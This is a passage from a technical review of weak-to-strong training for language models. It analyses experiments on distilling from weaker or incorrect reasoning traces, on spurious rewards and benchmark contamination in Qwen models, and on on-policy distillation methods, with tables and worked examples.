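|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 25.6 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 32.4 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 13.6 | 37.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 14.1 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| Average | | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |

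Training on only the incorrect traces, which all had wrong final answers, raised the average by 13 points. In Yuan and colleagues' table, this result is 1.8 points below training on all the traces, although they write that it was higher. They take the gain as evidence that the traces bring out an ability the student already has. That explanation is consistent with the result, since the student could not have learned to solve those problems by copying failed attempts at them.

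The averages also suggest that much of the elicited ability was the ability to give a usable answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions with four answer choices each, so random guessing would score 25%. The untrained student scored 14.1%, which suggests that it often failed to state a choice the scoring program could read. MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, shows a similar pattern. Training on all the traces from the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher roughly doubled the student's score there, from 13.6% to 26.8%, but lowered its MATH score. That teacher scored 9.9% on MinervaMath, so the student is unlikely to have learned much science from it. Together, GPQA and MinervaMath account for 70% of the average gain from incorrect traces.

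The student's answers also became longer. On AMC, they averaged 883 tokens before training, 1,546 after training on all of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's traces, and 1,122 after reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the student working through more steps when it answers.

The comparison between correct and incorrect traces also needs care, because much of the difference comes from a few AMC questions. Correct traces beat incorrect ones by 7 points on average across five equally weighted benchmarks. AMC accounts for 4 of those points, and its 20-point difference is eight questions at 2.5 points each. Correct traces beat reinforcement learning on AMC by two questions. The 7.8-point difference on MATH-500 between correct traces and all traces is more reliable, at nearly three standard errors. The choice of traces mattered much less for the larger students.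 The 32-billion-parameter student scored between 83.2% and 83.8% on MATH-500, whichever of the three datasets it was trained on.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether to keep wrong traces. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while one trained on only the 421 correct traces among them scored 43.3%. The difference is two questions, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and kept more of the long attempts at difficult problems. With Llama-3.1-8B and traces about reading comprehension, *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that correct traces worked best, followed by the full set and then incorrect traces, which is the same order Yuan and colleagues found for their smallest student.

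Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Shape of Thought* that a wrong trace might help because many of its steps may be right, and because its wording may be closer to the student's own than a human solution's would be. They trained several small models on traces from the larger Gemma-2-27B, so this was not weak-to-strong training, but they separated right from wrong traces in the same way. On GSM8K, with 594 examples in each training set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% after training on human solutions, 58% after correct model traces and 59% after wrong ones.

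A small check by hand supports their point about the steps. Of ten Gemma traces with wrong answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these flawed traces counted the ways to choose four courses out of six, given that English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. For programmes with only one mathematics course, it chose one further course where it should have chosen two. It still reached the right total of nine, because there are three ways to choose either one or two courses from three. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this trace and discard a sound solution with one arithmetic error.

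The task also mattered. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, all the student models Chandra and colleagues trained did about twice as well after training on correct traces as on wrong ones (38% against 21% for Llama). A single bad operation ruins a Countdown solution, so models may learn less from a failed one.

### Structure and content

Yuan and colleagues attribute their gains to the structure of the traces, but they never changed the structure and left everything else the same. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did. They took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that was more accurate than their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. These are average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

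| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| An equal number of traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

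(The published table gives 56.7 for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on wrong answers kept about three-quarters of the gain, as did removing every phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again". Disrupting the order of the steps removed most of the gain. Using steps from correct traces for other problems left the student worse than before training, even though the final written solution was unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps.

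The student was practically useless when every digit was replaced, so the results do not support ignoring content altogether. Structure and content are also hard to separate, because a step moved to the wrong place, or taken from a geometry problem and inserted into an algebra one, is false in its new context. A more cautious reading is that a student can tolerate many local errors if each step still follows from what came before.

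Chandra and colleagues found a similar limit. They had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. Their 2-billion-parameter student solved 12% of MATH-500 before training. It solved 23% after training on correct traces alone, 18% when a quarter of the traces were flawed, and 8% when all of them were. The flawed solutions were as close to the student's usual style as the correct ones, judging by the student's loss at the start of training, so familiar wording and a plausible layout were not enough to improve the student.

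The reasoning can also be wrong when the final answer is right. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained small models on correct answers preceded by incorrect traces. Accuracy was highest with incorrect traces on one question-answering dataset, with correct traces on another, and with no traces on a third. A student's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it reasons soundly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained only on valid traces was much more accurate on longer problems than one trained without them, but on the longest problems tested, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace.

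In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on short textbook-style solutions lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4% and shortened its answers from 684 to 515 tokens. Training on long traces raised the score to 89.2% and lengthened the answers to 3,972 tokens. Weak teachers that write long solutions could therefore be more useful than accurate teachers that write short ones.

### What the teachers had already learned

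Yuan and colleagues tested a version of that idea by comparing teachers trained with and without reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH-500 after training on all the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 67.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher trained without it, even though that teacher was slightly more accurate than the smaller one. On AMC, the student scored 52.5% with the smaller teacher and 40.0% with the larger one. Among teachers trained without reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters made no meaningful difference to the student.

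From this, Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. The 0.5-billion-parameter teacher is an exception. It had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but the student trained on its unfiltered traces scored 52.0%, far below the 67.2% from the large teacher without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to make a teacher's traces more useful only if the teacher also gets enough of the problems right.

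Reinforcement learning also gives the teacher information from verified answers. Yuan and colleagues followed the project that had trained the teachers when choosing their training problems, so the teachers had probably practised on many of the questions they later wrote traces for. Even the "unfiltered" dataset therefore contained information from an answer key, and filtering for the correct-only dataset used the key a second time.

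Yuan and colleagues report that imitating correct traces took about a twenty-fifth as much training time as reinforcement learning on the student. But the method still required reinforcement learning on the teacher and known answers to the problems. It is therefore better described as a way to transfer the results of reinforcement learning from a small model to a larger one than as a replacement for reinforcement learning.

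It is also unclear whether the student needed the teacher's traces at all. A student can solve many of the training problems itself, and Yuan and colleagues did not report training it on its own correct solutions. Yang and colleagues found that the student's own traces generally worked better than the weak ones, but they used older models without reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over.

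### Whether Qwen students are a special case

All of Yuan and colleagues' student models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and these models sometimes improve even when their training contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to several models but replaced the usual reward for right answers. One version rewarded attempts at random, and another rewarded only attempts that matched a particular wrong answer.

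On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% and reached 70.8% with random rewards, 73.5% with rewards for wrong answers and 78.5% with rewards for right ones. Yuan and colleagues used the same model as their smallest student, and it reached 70.2% when trained on incorrect traces, 71.2% on all traces and 79.0% on correct traces. The two studies used different prompts and training methods, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, the random-reward result shows that this model can reach about 70% on this benchmark without learning anything about which answers are right, so the 79.0% is stronger evidence that the traces helped than the scores near 70% are.

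One suggested cause is a behavior specific to Qwen2.5-Math, which often writes Python code as part of its reasoning even though it cannot run the code. Shao and colleagues found that its answers on MATH-500 were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. They attribute this increase to clipping, a rule in the reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. In their account, clipping tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often.

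Clipping cannot explain Yuan and colleagues' result, because supervised fine-tuning does not use it. The one example they print in full also shows the opposite change in style, from code to prose. The solver has to work out that the answer is the last digit of $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \cdots + 11^{10}$. The untrained student miscounted the possibilities, wrote Python code to calculate $3^{10}$, and answered 9. The weak teacher found the right sum and took the last digit of each term, but wrote that $5^{10}$ ends in 0 instead of 5. After training, the student set the problem out in prose, as the teacher had, but corrected the teacher's mistake and got the right answer, 5.

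### Memorised questions and poor starting scores

Qwen models may also have seen the test questions before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question's text and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions and 42.2% of AMC questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8% of MATH-500 questions and no AMC questions. Neither model could complete any questions from LiveMathBench, which were published later. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when rewarded for correct answers but not when rewarded at random. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers.

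If training merely helped the student recall answers, Yuan and colleagues' scores on MATH-500 and AMC would exaggerate its improvement in reasoning. Contamination is a much weaker explanation for MinervaMath, where the same model could complete only 0.4% of questions, but the student's low starting score there suggests a format problem. OlympiadBench may be the most informative of the five benchmarks. It has the most questions, correct traces raised the score from 25.6% to 39.3%, and the untrained score shows no obvious sign of a format problem. However, Wu and colleagues' memorisation test did not include it.

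The untrained scores on the other benchmarks may also be too low, because Yuan and colleagues used a chat template for their more capable models. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models, which had not yet learned to hold conversations, did substantially worse with the official template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from the model adapting to the template and regaining the accuracy it had without it.

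*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a piece of unrelated text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, about as much as Yuan and colleagues' best weak-trace training did. If that model also started from 49.4%, the new prompt would have taken it to about 69%, still ten points short of what correct weak traces achieved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed improvements in reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt with some solved examples can achieve without training, but Yuan and colleagues' baseline had no solved examples.

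Researchers still disagree about how far contamination explains the Qwen results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that its training problems are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though this does not rule out memorised test questions. A review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes contamination, clipping and the model's general strength as competing explanations and considers the question open. It adds that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes the broader view that even random updates can strengthen a useful behaviour if the model already shows it in response to the prompt.

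These objections weaken the evidence from incorrect traces more than the evidence from correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not improve after just any training, since unfiltered traces from the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher lowered its MATH score by eight points. The 17-point difference between the student's scores after training on that teacher's full and filtered datasets is also hard to explain by format or contamination, because both datasets came from the same teacher in the same style and the student was evaluated on the same test.

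### Which students might benefit

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why Qwen responds so readily. Weak supervision here means reinforcement learning with very few problems, wrong labels or rewards based on the model's own outputs, without a weaker teacher. When each model was trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 updates and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its maximum training reward after 55 updates and gained 10.8 points. Llama had learned to get the eight problems right but had learned less that applied to new ones.

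Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's throughout training, so a lack of variety does not explain the difference. But Llama's written steps supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues call this support reasoning faithfulness, and they attribute the contrast to pretraining, since Qwen's included far more mathematics.

When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on explicit reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, it improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Further pretraining on mathematics increased the benefit of the traces but could not replace them.

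This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that written reasoning is worth imitating, and it makes the gains from incorrect traces less puzzling. It also means that their results may depend on students with unusually strong mathematical pretraining. Chandra and colleagues' Gemma and Llama students did improve with wrong traces, but those traces came from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues' Llama2 student had weaker teachers, and plain imitation worked far less well than putting four examples in the prompt. A direct test would train a Llama or OLMo student on traces from Yuan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and, separately, on an equal number of the student's own correct traces. It would then compare the two results on problems written after the models' training data ends.

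## Weak models as scorers of the student's own reasoning

In on-policy distillation, the student generates all the text it trains on, and the weak model supplies only probabilities. The student is never given a weak model's solution, during training or when it answers new questions. This rules out several candidate causes of the gains, including copying a longer answer format and learning from a variety of attempts by other models.

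### How on-policy distillation works

Each update moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position in a solution the student has just written. The updated student then writes solutions for the next batch of questions.

In the simplest version, each token $y_t$ that the student wrote gets a score of

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the question and the solution so far. The score is positive if the teacher $\pi_T$ gives the token a higher probability than the student $\pi_S$ does, and training then makes the token more likely. Yu and colleagues use a fuller version that compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position.

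A student that imitates a teacher's finished solutions gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice and doesn't require a finished solution. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) used a more accurate teacher to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on only the opening of each solution, up to a tenth of the usual maximum length. The student averaged 53.3% on three sets of competition problems after 5.3 hours of training, compared with 54.8% after 29.7 hours with full solutions.

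The score depends only on the two models' probabilities, not on whether the solution is right, so the imitation limit applies again, this time at every token. Suppose the student gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 and a weaker teacher gives it 0.6. The token then gets a score of $\log(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$, and training makes the student less likely to produce it.

Zhang and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles of the two models in the experiment above, so that the less accurate R1-Distill-1.5B taught JustRL-R1-1.5B. The stronger model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell toward the weaker model's, even though the stronger model was trained only on the openings of its own solutions. This result comes from one pair of models on one 30-question test, but it is what we would expect from the loss.

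### Adding the difference between two weak models

Yu and colleagues' method, Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation, uses a pair of weak models, one better than the other, and trains the student on the difference between them. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. The student's target is

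$$\pi_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

where $z_{\text{base}}$ is the logits of a frozen copy of the untrained student, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are those of the better and worse weak models, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the difference counts. In terms of probabilities, the target multiplies the student's original probability for each token by $(\pi^{+}/\pi^{-})^{\alpha}$ and rescales.

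Take the sum 8 + 5 + 3 + 12 again, and suppose that "28" and "38" are the only possible next tokens:

| | Probability of "28" | Probability of "38" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained student | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Better weak model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worse weak model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Target with $\alpha = 1$ | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The better weak model gives "28" 2.5 times the probability that the worse one does, and "38" 0.625 times. Multiplying the student's probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 by these ratios gives 1.5 and 0.25, which rescale to 0.86 and 0.14. Plain distillation from the better weak model would have lowered the student's probability of "28" from 0.60 to 0.50.

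If both weak models make the same mistake equally often, the ratios are 1 and the target is just the untrained student. But because the formula doesn't check the answer, the method teaches the student any mistake that the better weak model makes more often than the worse one.

In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-8B and the weak models were two versions of Qwen3-4B, one before reinforcement learning and one after. These are average accuracies on four sets of competition problems, with 32 sampled solutions per problem:

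| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| 4B model before reinforcement learning | 14.9 |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 |
| 8B student before training | 17.0 |
| 8B student after supervised fine-tuning on the trained 4B model's traces | 45.7 |
| 8B student after plain on-policy distillation from the trained 4B model | 46.5 |
| 8B student after the new method | 51.8 |

The trained 4B model is smaller than the student but not otherwise weaker, and imitating its traces produced 82% of the new method's gain. But the new method left the student three points above the 4B model, while plain distillation left it about two points below. The new method beat plain distillation on all four sets, by 4.5 to 6.8 points, though each update took about 20% longer.

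When Yu and colleagues used two untrained weak models, both less accurate than the student, the student's average accuracy on four problem sets rose by 6.0 points to 23.0%. Almost half of that gain came from one set, where accuracy rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. On three sets of programming problems, the average rose by only 1.2 points. Replacing the 0.6B weak model with a 1.7B one reduced the 6.0-point gain to 4.7 points, which they attribute to the smaller difference in ability between the two weak models.

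This is some of the best evidence that a less accurate model can supply a useful signal. The student saw no correct answers and no text by other models. The worse of the two weak models is subtracted from the better one, so they don't act as two independent opinions. The student benefits from the direction in which a small model's predictions change as it gets larger.

A single weak model can provide both scores. In a third experiment, the same 4B model scored each solution twice, once with a correct hint and once with a wrong one. Using the difference between the two scores raised the student's accuracy by 1.4 points in mathematics and 1.1 in programming. This version, however, requires known correct answers.

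Some of the gain from the untrained pair may come from sharpening, which makes the tokens a model already prefers more probable. Yu and colleagues tested their models at a sampling temperature of 1, where a less confident model often picks unlikely tokens. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) measured the effect of sharpening in a programming experiment by using a sharpened copy of the student as its own teacher. The student gained 1.8 points, about a quarter of what it gained from a better teacher. Running the same control on the 8B student would show how much of its six-point gain came from the weak models.

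### Rescaling the student's own updates

Park and colleagues use an answer checker to determine what the student learns, and use the weak model only to speed up the learning. Their method, On-Policy Reverse Distillation, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. At each position, this produces a gradient $g_t$, which lists how much to raise or lower the logit of every possible next token.

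The weak teacher has already been through reinforcement learning, and a copy from before that training is also available. Subtracting the copy's logits from the teacher's shows how training changed the teacher's preferences at that position. The method keeps only the direction of this change, as a vector $d_t$ of length one, and uses it to modify the student's gradient:

$$\tilde g_t = g_t + \lambda\,(d_t\cdot g_t)\,d_t$$

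The product $d_t\cdot g_t$ measures how far the student's gradient points in the teacher's direction. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.5, the gradient's component in that direction grows by half and the rest stays the same. For example, if the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the teacher's direction is $(1, 0)$, the new gradient is $(4.5, 4)$.

The result is the same if the teacher's direction is $(-1, 0)$. The teacher sets the line along which the student moves faster, and the answer checker sets which way it moves. Early in training, the method uses a smaller $\lambda$ when the student's gradient opposes the teacher's direction, because the student's first attempts are less reliable. A zero gradient stays zero, so the teacher can't move the student toward a target of its own.

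The student reached its teacher's accuracy with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone. Each update took 11.9% longer, so training time would fall by roughly 25% to 63%. This doesn't count training the teacher, which a developer would have to do if no suitable small model already existed.

In mathematics, an 8B student scored 26.0% before training and averaged 51.9% with a 4B teacher that scored 38.7%. With reinforcement learning alone, the student averaged 39.4%. Both averages cover five points during training, so they reflect how fast the student learned as well as its final score. As in the main experiment by Yu and colleagues, the small teacher was considerably more accurate than the untrained student.

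Park and colleagues also trained one 8B student with four 4B specialists, each of which had practiced a different kind of puzzle. The results, again averaged over five checkpoints for the trained students, were:

| Puzzle | Specialist | Reinforcement learning alone | Plain multi-teacher distillation | New method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knights & Knaves | 57.5 | 64.9 | 57.1 | 80.7 |
| Quantum Lock | 46.6 | 43.9 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
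| String Manipulation | 32.0 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 39.7 |
| Countdown | 42.5 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| Average | 44.7 | 47.7 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

The student started at 5.0%, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for most of the improvement, and the specialists' guidance adds 11 points. With that guidance, the student reached the specialists' average in 55% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone. On each question, only one of the four teachers guided the student, the specialist in that kind of puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that one student can learn from several specialists, but not that guidance from several teachers on the same question is useful.

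Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the change in the teacher matters. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the teacher's solutions had become much shorter during its own training. When the student was trained using the difference between the trained teacher and its untrained version, it quickly learned to write shorter solutions but got stuck at 52.5%. Park and colleagues then replaced the untrained version with a copy from 30 updates into the teacher's training, after most of the shortening had happened. With the same teacher, the student reached 89.5%.

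The method depends on the student solving at least some of the problems. In a test with a 1.7B student and a larger teacher, most of the student's answers to one kind of puzzle were invalid. When all attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so the gradient is zero. The student stayed below 20% with this method but reached 40.5% with plain on-policy distillation, which doesn't need a reward.

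### Comparing the methods

Park and colleagues compared their method with several others on AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle, using 4B teachers and 8B students. The averages were:

| Method | What the small model contributes | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Untrained student | Nothing | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Nothing | 45.4 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | Probabilities to match | 45.7 |
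| Fine-tuning on correct traces, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments | Text to imitate | 48.6 |
| Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation | A difference to add to the student | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed attempts (S2L-PO) | Additional attempts at each problem | 54.2 |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | A direction for rescaling updates | 60.8 |

The small teachers averaged 44.0%. All the trained scores are averages over several checkpoints.

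Fine-tuning on correct traces did almost as well as adding the difference between two models, which scored 7.5 points higher on AIME and about three points lower on each kind of puzzle. Neither method used an answer checker on the student's own work. The two highest-scoring methods did, so part of their lead may come from the checker. But reinforcement learning alone used the same checker and scored only 45.4%, so the small model also helped.

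S2L-PO is the only method in the table that gives the student another model's attempts alongside its own during reinforcement learning. It was designed to use the variety of an untrained small model's attempts, but Park and colleagues used the trained teacher instead. Its high score could therefore come from the teacher's accuracy, the variety of the attempts or both.

Another method, Direct-OPD, rewards the student for following the change in the weak teacher. It averaged 37.8%, lower than plain distillation, so the change isn't always useful. Park and colleagues ran Direct-OPD and Yu and colleagues' method with the settings from the original papers, and note that both are sensitive to how strongly the change is applied. Tuning them for these tasks might have narrowed the gap.

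### Whether a close teacher is better than a strong one

A teacher can be accurate and still give poor feedback on text it would never have written. Ma compared three teachers for a 9B student that averaged 7.1 out of 100 on 172 programming problems. One was a copy of the student that had been through reinforcement learning. The other two were separately developed models that scored much higher:

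| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score after distillation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy of the student after reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35.0 | 3.2 |

Both stronger teachers made the student worse. The student's scores are averages over two or three training runs. Ma measured each teacher's closeness to the student by the probability it assigned to the untrained student's reasoning. On a geometric average, the copy assigned the student's tokens about 2% less probability than the student did, and the stronger teachers each assigned about 11% or 12% less.

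The result was similar in mathematics, as Ma had predicted. A 1.5B student started at 47.4%. It reached 55.2% when taught by a reinforcement-trained copy of itself that scored 57.0%, but only 48.2% when taught by a 32B model that scored 77.4%.

All of these teachers were more accurate than their students, so the experiments were not weak-to-strong by that measure. In both cases the closest teacher was also a descendant of the student, and the mathematics teacher had already been trained on the student's training problems, so closeness may not explain the difference in results. When Ma tried the programming teachers on a version of the student first fine-tuned on Flash's solutions, the closest teacher lowered the score by 1.3 points and the most distant one raised it by 0.5. Neither change was statistically significant.

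A teacher's closeness to the student also can't be enough, because the closest possible teacher is the student itself, which has nothing new to teach. The practical benefit in these experiments was small. Distillation took about 57 GPU-hours, but training the programming teacher had taken about 1,243, and the student ended up slightly worse than the teacher the developer already had.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker version of the same pattern. The student was Qwen3-1.7B before any post-training. Its average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 4.5% to 28.1% with a 1.7B teacher and to 26.7% with a 4B teacher, although the 4B teacher was the stronger model, averaging 65.4% against 50.2%. Limiting the most extreme token scores reduced the gap between the two students to half a percentage point.

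The order changed when the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. On four competition sets, it averaged 33.4% with the 1.7B teacher and 34.4% with the 4B teacher. The 1.7B teacher was descended from this student, but that gave it no advantage here. The 4B teacher's one-point lead is small, but it contrasts sharply with the collapse that Ma saw with stronger teachers.

Wang and colleagues propose a different test of a teacher, informativeness, which is the teacher's average token score on the student's correct solutions minus its average on the incorrect ones. A positive value means the teacher tends to score the student's reasoning higher when it is correct. For the base student, the 4B teacher's value stayed negative, while the 1.7B teacher's started negative and became positive. A developer needs known answers to calculate informativeness, but unlike closeness, it wouldn't rate a teacher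 higher just for agreeing with the student.

These results suggest a second reason why Yu and colleagues' method does better than plain distillation. The method builds its target on the student's own probabilities, which keeps the target relatively close to the student. Part of the method's five-point advantage may come from this closeness and part from subtracting what the weak models have in common. Consistent with this, the method did worse on most benchmarks when $\alpha$ was large enough to move the target far from the student.

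Wang and colleagues also tested whether distillation gave the student new abilities. They let the student attempt each problem up to 1,024 times, before and after distillation. The trained versions solved more problems with a few attempts, but the untrained student caught up as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the teachers mostly made the student more likely to find solutions it could already reach (elicitation) rather than giving it new knowledge.

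### Learning from an earlier version of the student

The weak model doesn't have to be a separate model at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use an earlier version of the student, saved before its first round of fine-tuning. Their method trains on reference solutions, like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but combines the logits of the current and earlier versions before calculating the loss:

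$$z_{\text{mix}} = \lambda z_{\text{strong}} + (1-\lambda)z_{\text{weak}}$$

Training then raises the probability that the mixture gives to the correct next token. It updates both versions, but the developer keeps only the stronger one, which answers new questions by itself.

Mixing in the earlier version during training pushes the student harder against wrong tokens to which the earlier version gives more probability than the student does. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push against a wrong token is proportional to the probability the student gives it, so a wrong token at 0.02 gets little correction. If that token and the correct one are the only options, and the earlier version gives the wrong one 0.30, the mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it about 0.086. Half of the resulting push goes to the student, which is still about twice the push it would have received alone.

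The method also chooses which examples to train on, favoring those where the student is still uncertain or where its uncertainty has changed since the earlier version. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 64.2% to 69.1% for a 4B model, from 66.9% to 72.8% for an 8B model, and from 53.4% to 56.3% for a 3B model. In a separate test of the 4B model on three benchmarks, choosing examples alone added 1.9 points, mixing logits alone added 3.8, and doing both added 5.5. Two more correct answers on a 30-question AIME account for 2.2 of those 5.5 points, and each result comes from a single run.

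Ordinary fine-tuning used the same reference solutions and the same two passes over the data, so more text or knowing the correct answers can't explain the gains. Regularisation is a more plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues compared their method with NEFTune, which adds random noise during fine-tuning, and found that NEFTune gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points on the same models. This suggests that the earlier version contributes more than noise. Mixing in a less confident copy of the current student would be a closer control, because it would also strengthen the push against wrong tokens without using the earlier version's particular mistakes.

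Chen and colleagues group their work, Weak-Driven Learning, with other methods that improve a model using weaker versions or different prompts. One is LightReasoner (2025), which examines whether small language models can teach large ones to reason. In Weak-Driven Learning, the weak and strong models come from the same training run, so a weaker model can be useful even when it provides neither an independent assessment nor knowledge from another source.

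## Experiments that hold the budget or the amount of data fixed

A smaller model needs less computation to write a solution, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can collect more solutions from it. An experiment that takes the same number of solutions from each model ignores this advantage. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gave a weak and a strong model the same amount of computation for writing solutions. One of the students was the strong model itself, so the study also compares training on a weaker model's correct solutions with training on the student's own. The experiments described earlier, with small teachers trained by reinforcement learning, did not include this comparison.

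### Three weak samples for one strong one

A language model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to generate a token. If it writes $S$ solutions to each of $n$ questions, and each solution has $W$ tokens, the total is

$$C = 2P \cdot W \cdot S \cdot n$$

Setting the totals for the weak and strong models equal, and cancelling what they have in common, gives

$$\frac{S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{strong}}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}$$

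Google's Gemma2-27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma2-9B, so one solution from the larger model takes as much compute to generate as three from the smaller. Bansal and colleagues compared the two models at a small budget, with one solution per question from the larger model and three from the smaller, and at a large budget, with ten and thirty.

The calculation assumes that both models write solutions of the same length. That is plausible for two models from one family, but the GSM8K traces of the two large models discussed earlier differed in length by a factor of 2.7. If the smaller model wrote 2.7 times as much, the three-to-one ratio would shrink to 1.1 to one.

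Extra attempts can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose the strong model solves a question with probability $p$ in one attempt, and the weak model does so with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, three weak ones are more likely to include a correct solution when

$$1-(1-q)^3 > p$$

For a question that the strong model solves half the time, the weak model needs to solve it only 21% of the time.

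### What the two models produced

The models attempted the training problems from MATH and GSM8K, and the researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer. They then measured coverage and what they call diversity, the number of distinct correct solutions per question. The 9B model did better on both:

| Advantage of the 9B data | MATH, small budget | MATH, large budget | GSM8K, small budget | GSM8K, large budget |
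|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage, in points | 11 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Distinct correct solutions | 86% | 125% | 134% | 158% |

The 9B model's solutions more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers read 50 filtered solutions from each model, the rate was 7% higher for the 9B model on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. These differences amount to only a few solutions, but a larger sample graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. One problem asked for the probability that three dice give a product of 180. This requires a 5 and two 6s, which can fall in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. The generated solution used 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, but it also listed three orders and answered 1/72.

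The paper gives inconsistent figures for the 9B model's coverage on MATH with thirty attempts, 43% in one experiment and 70.7% in another. The higher figure fits the rest of the data, and the lower one probably belongs to the three-attempt dataset.

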